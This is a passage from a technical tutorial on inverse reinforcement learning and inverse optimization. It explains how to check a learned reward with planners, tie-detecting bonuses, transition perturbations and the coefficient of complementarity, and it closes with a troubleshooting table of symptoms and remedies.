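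The designer can penalise rewards that make unobserved actions look optimal, as Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest, but this also steers the agent away from good actions that no demonstrator tried. Calculating the penalty also requires an estimate of where the unobserved actions lead.

### Checking the reward

The simplest check is to solve the forward problem again under the finished reward, preferably with a different planner, and confirm that the target behaviour's return equals the best return the planner finds. This catches sign errors, missing constraints and solver tolerances that are too loose.

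This doesn't rule out ties, because the planner may have picked the target from several equally good policies. To check for ties, the designer can add a small bonus to every non-target action and run the planner again. If another policy now scores higher, the margin per action is smaller than the bonus. The designer can find the margin by trying different bonuses, without listing any policies. For the robot's reward (0.5, 0, 2, 0), the optimal policy changes once the bonus exceeds 0.5.

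Next, the designer can change the transition probabilities within their likely error and solve the problem again after each change, ideally testing the worst plausible cases as well as random ones.

The designer should then train the kind of agent that will use the reward, several times from different starting points, and compare its return with the target's under that reward. If the agent's return is lower, it hasn't found the best policy. If its return is reliably higher, the target isn't optimal and the constraints are wrong or incomplete. If the returns are equal but the agent behaves differently, the two behaviours are tied under that reward.

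In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write rewards as program code from expert demonstrations, so people can read and test the code. Agents trained on these rewards in simulated control and phone-use tasks did well compared with imitation learning and with agents trained on the true reward.

For a target that comes from noisy data, there is also a measure of how well any objective can explain it. Chan, Lee and Terekhov (2019), in *Inverse Optimization: Closed-form Solutions, Geometry and Goodness of fit*, define the coefficient of complementarity for linear problems as

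ρ = 1 − (smallest error) / (average error over all constraints).

The smallest error is the distance from the observed decision to the nearest decision that some non-zero costs make optimal. The average error is the distance from the observed decision to the allowed decisions on each constraint, averaged over the constraints. Like R² in regression, ρ lies between 0 and 1 and never falls when the model allows more costs to be non-zero. A value of 1 means some costs fit exactly, while 0 means the best costs fit no better than the average constraint. Other versions measure error as the loss in objective value.

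In the unit square, the average observation was (0.05, 0.2). Its distances from the four edges are 0.05, 0.2, 0.95 and 0.8, which average 0.5, so ρ is 0.9. But the best-fitting costs are (1, 0), which make every point on the left edge optimal. A high ρ therefore shows that the demonstrations are nearly optimal for some objective, but not that an agent with that objective would copy them.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
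|---|---|---|
| The solver returns zero or constant rewards | No constraint excludes them | Require a margin or a lead over a poor policy |
| No reward gives a positive margin | The target is impossible, or the states or features leave out something important | Change the target, or add the missing information |
| The planner finds a policy better than the target | A comparison is missing or wrong | Add or correct it and solve again |
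| A small bonus for other actions changes the best policy | A tie or a very small margin | Require a larger margin |
| The target fails under small changes to the transitions | The margin is too small for the error in the estimates | Collect more data, or include the extreme cases as environments |
| The trained agent earns less than the target would | It hasn't found the best policy | Make the reward more informative, or improve exploration |
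| The trained agent earns a high learned reward through actions missing from the data | The reward is wrong for those actions | Collect data on them, or penalise them |
| ρ is low | The demonstrations are noisy, or the model of the task is wrong | Clean the data, or revise the constraints and features |
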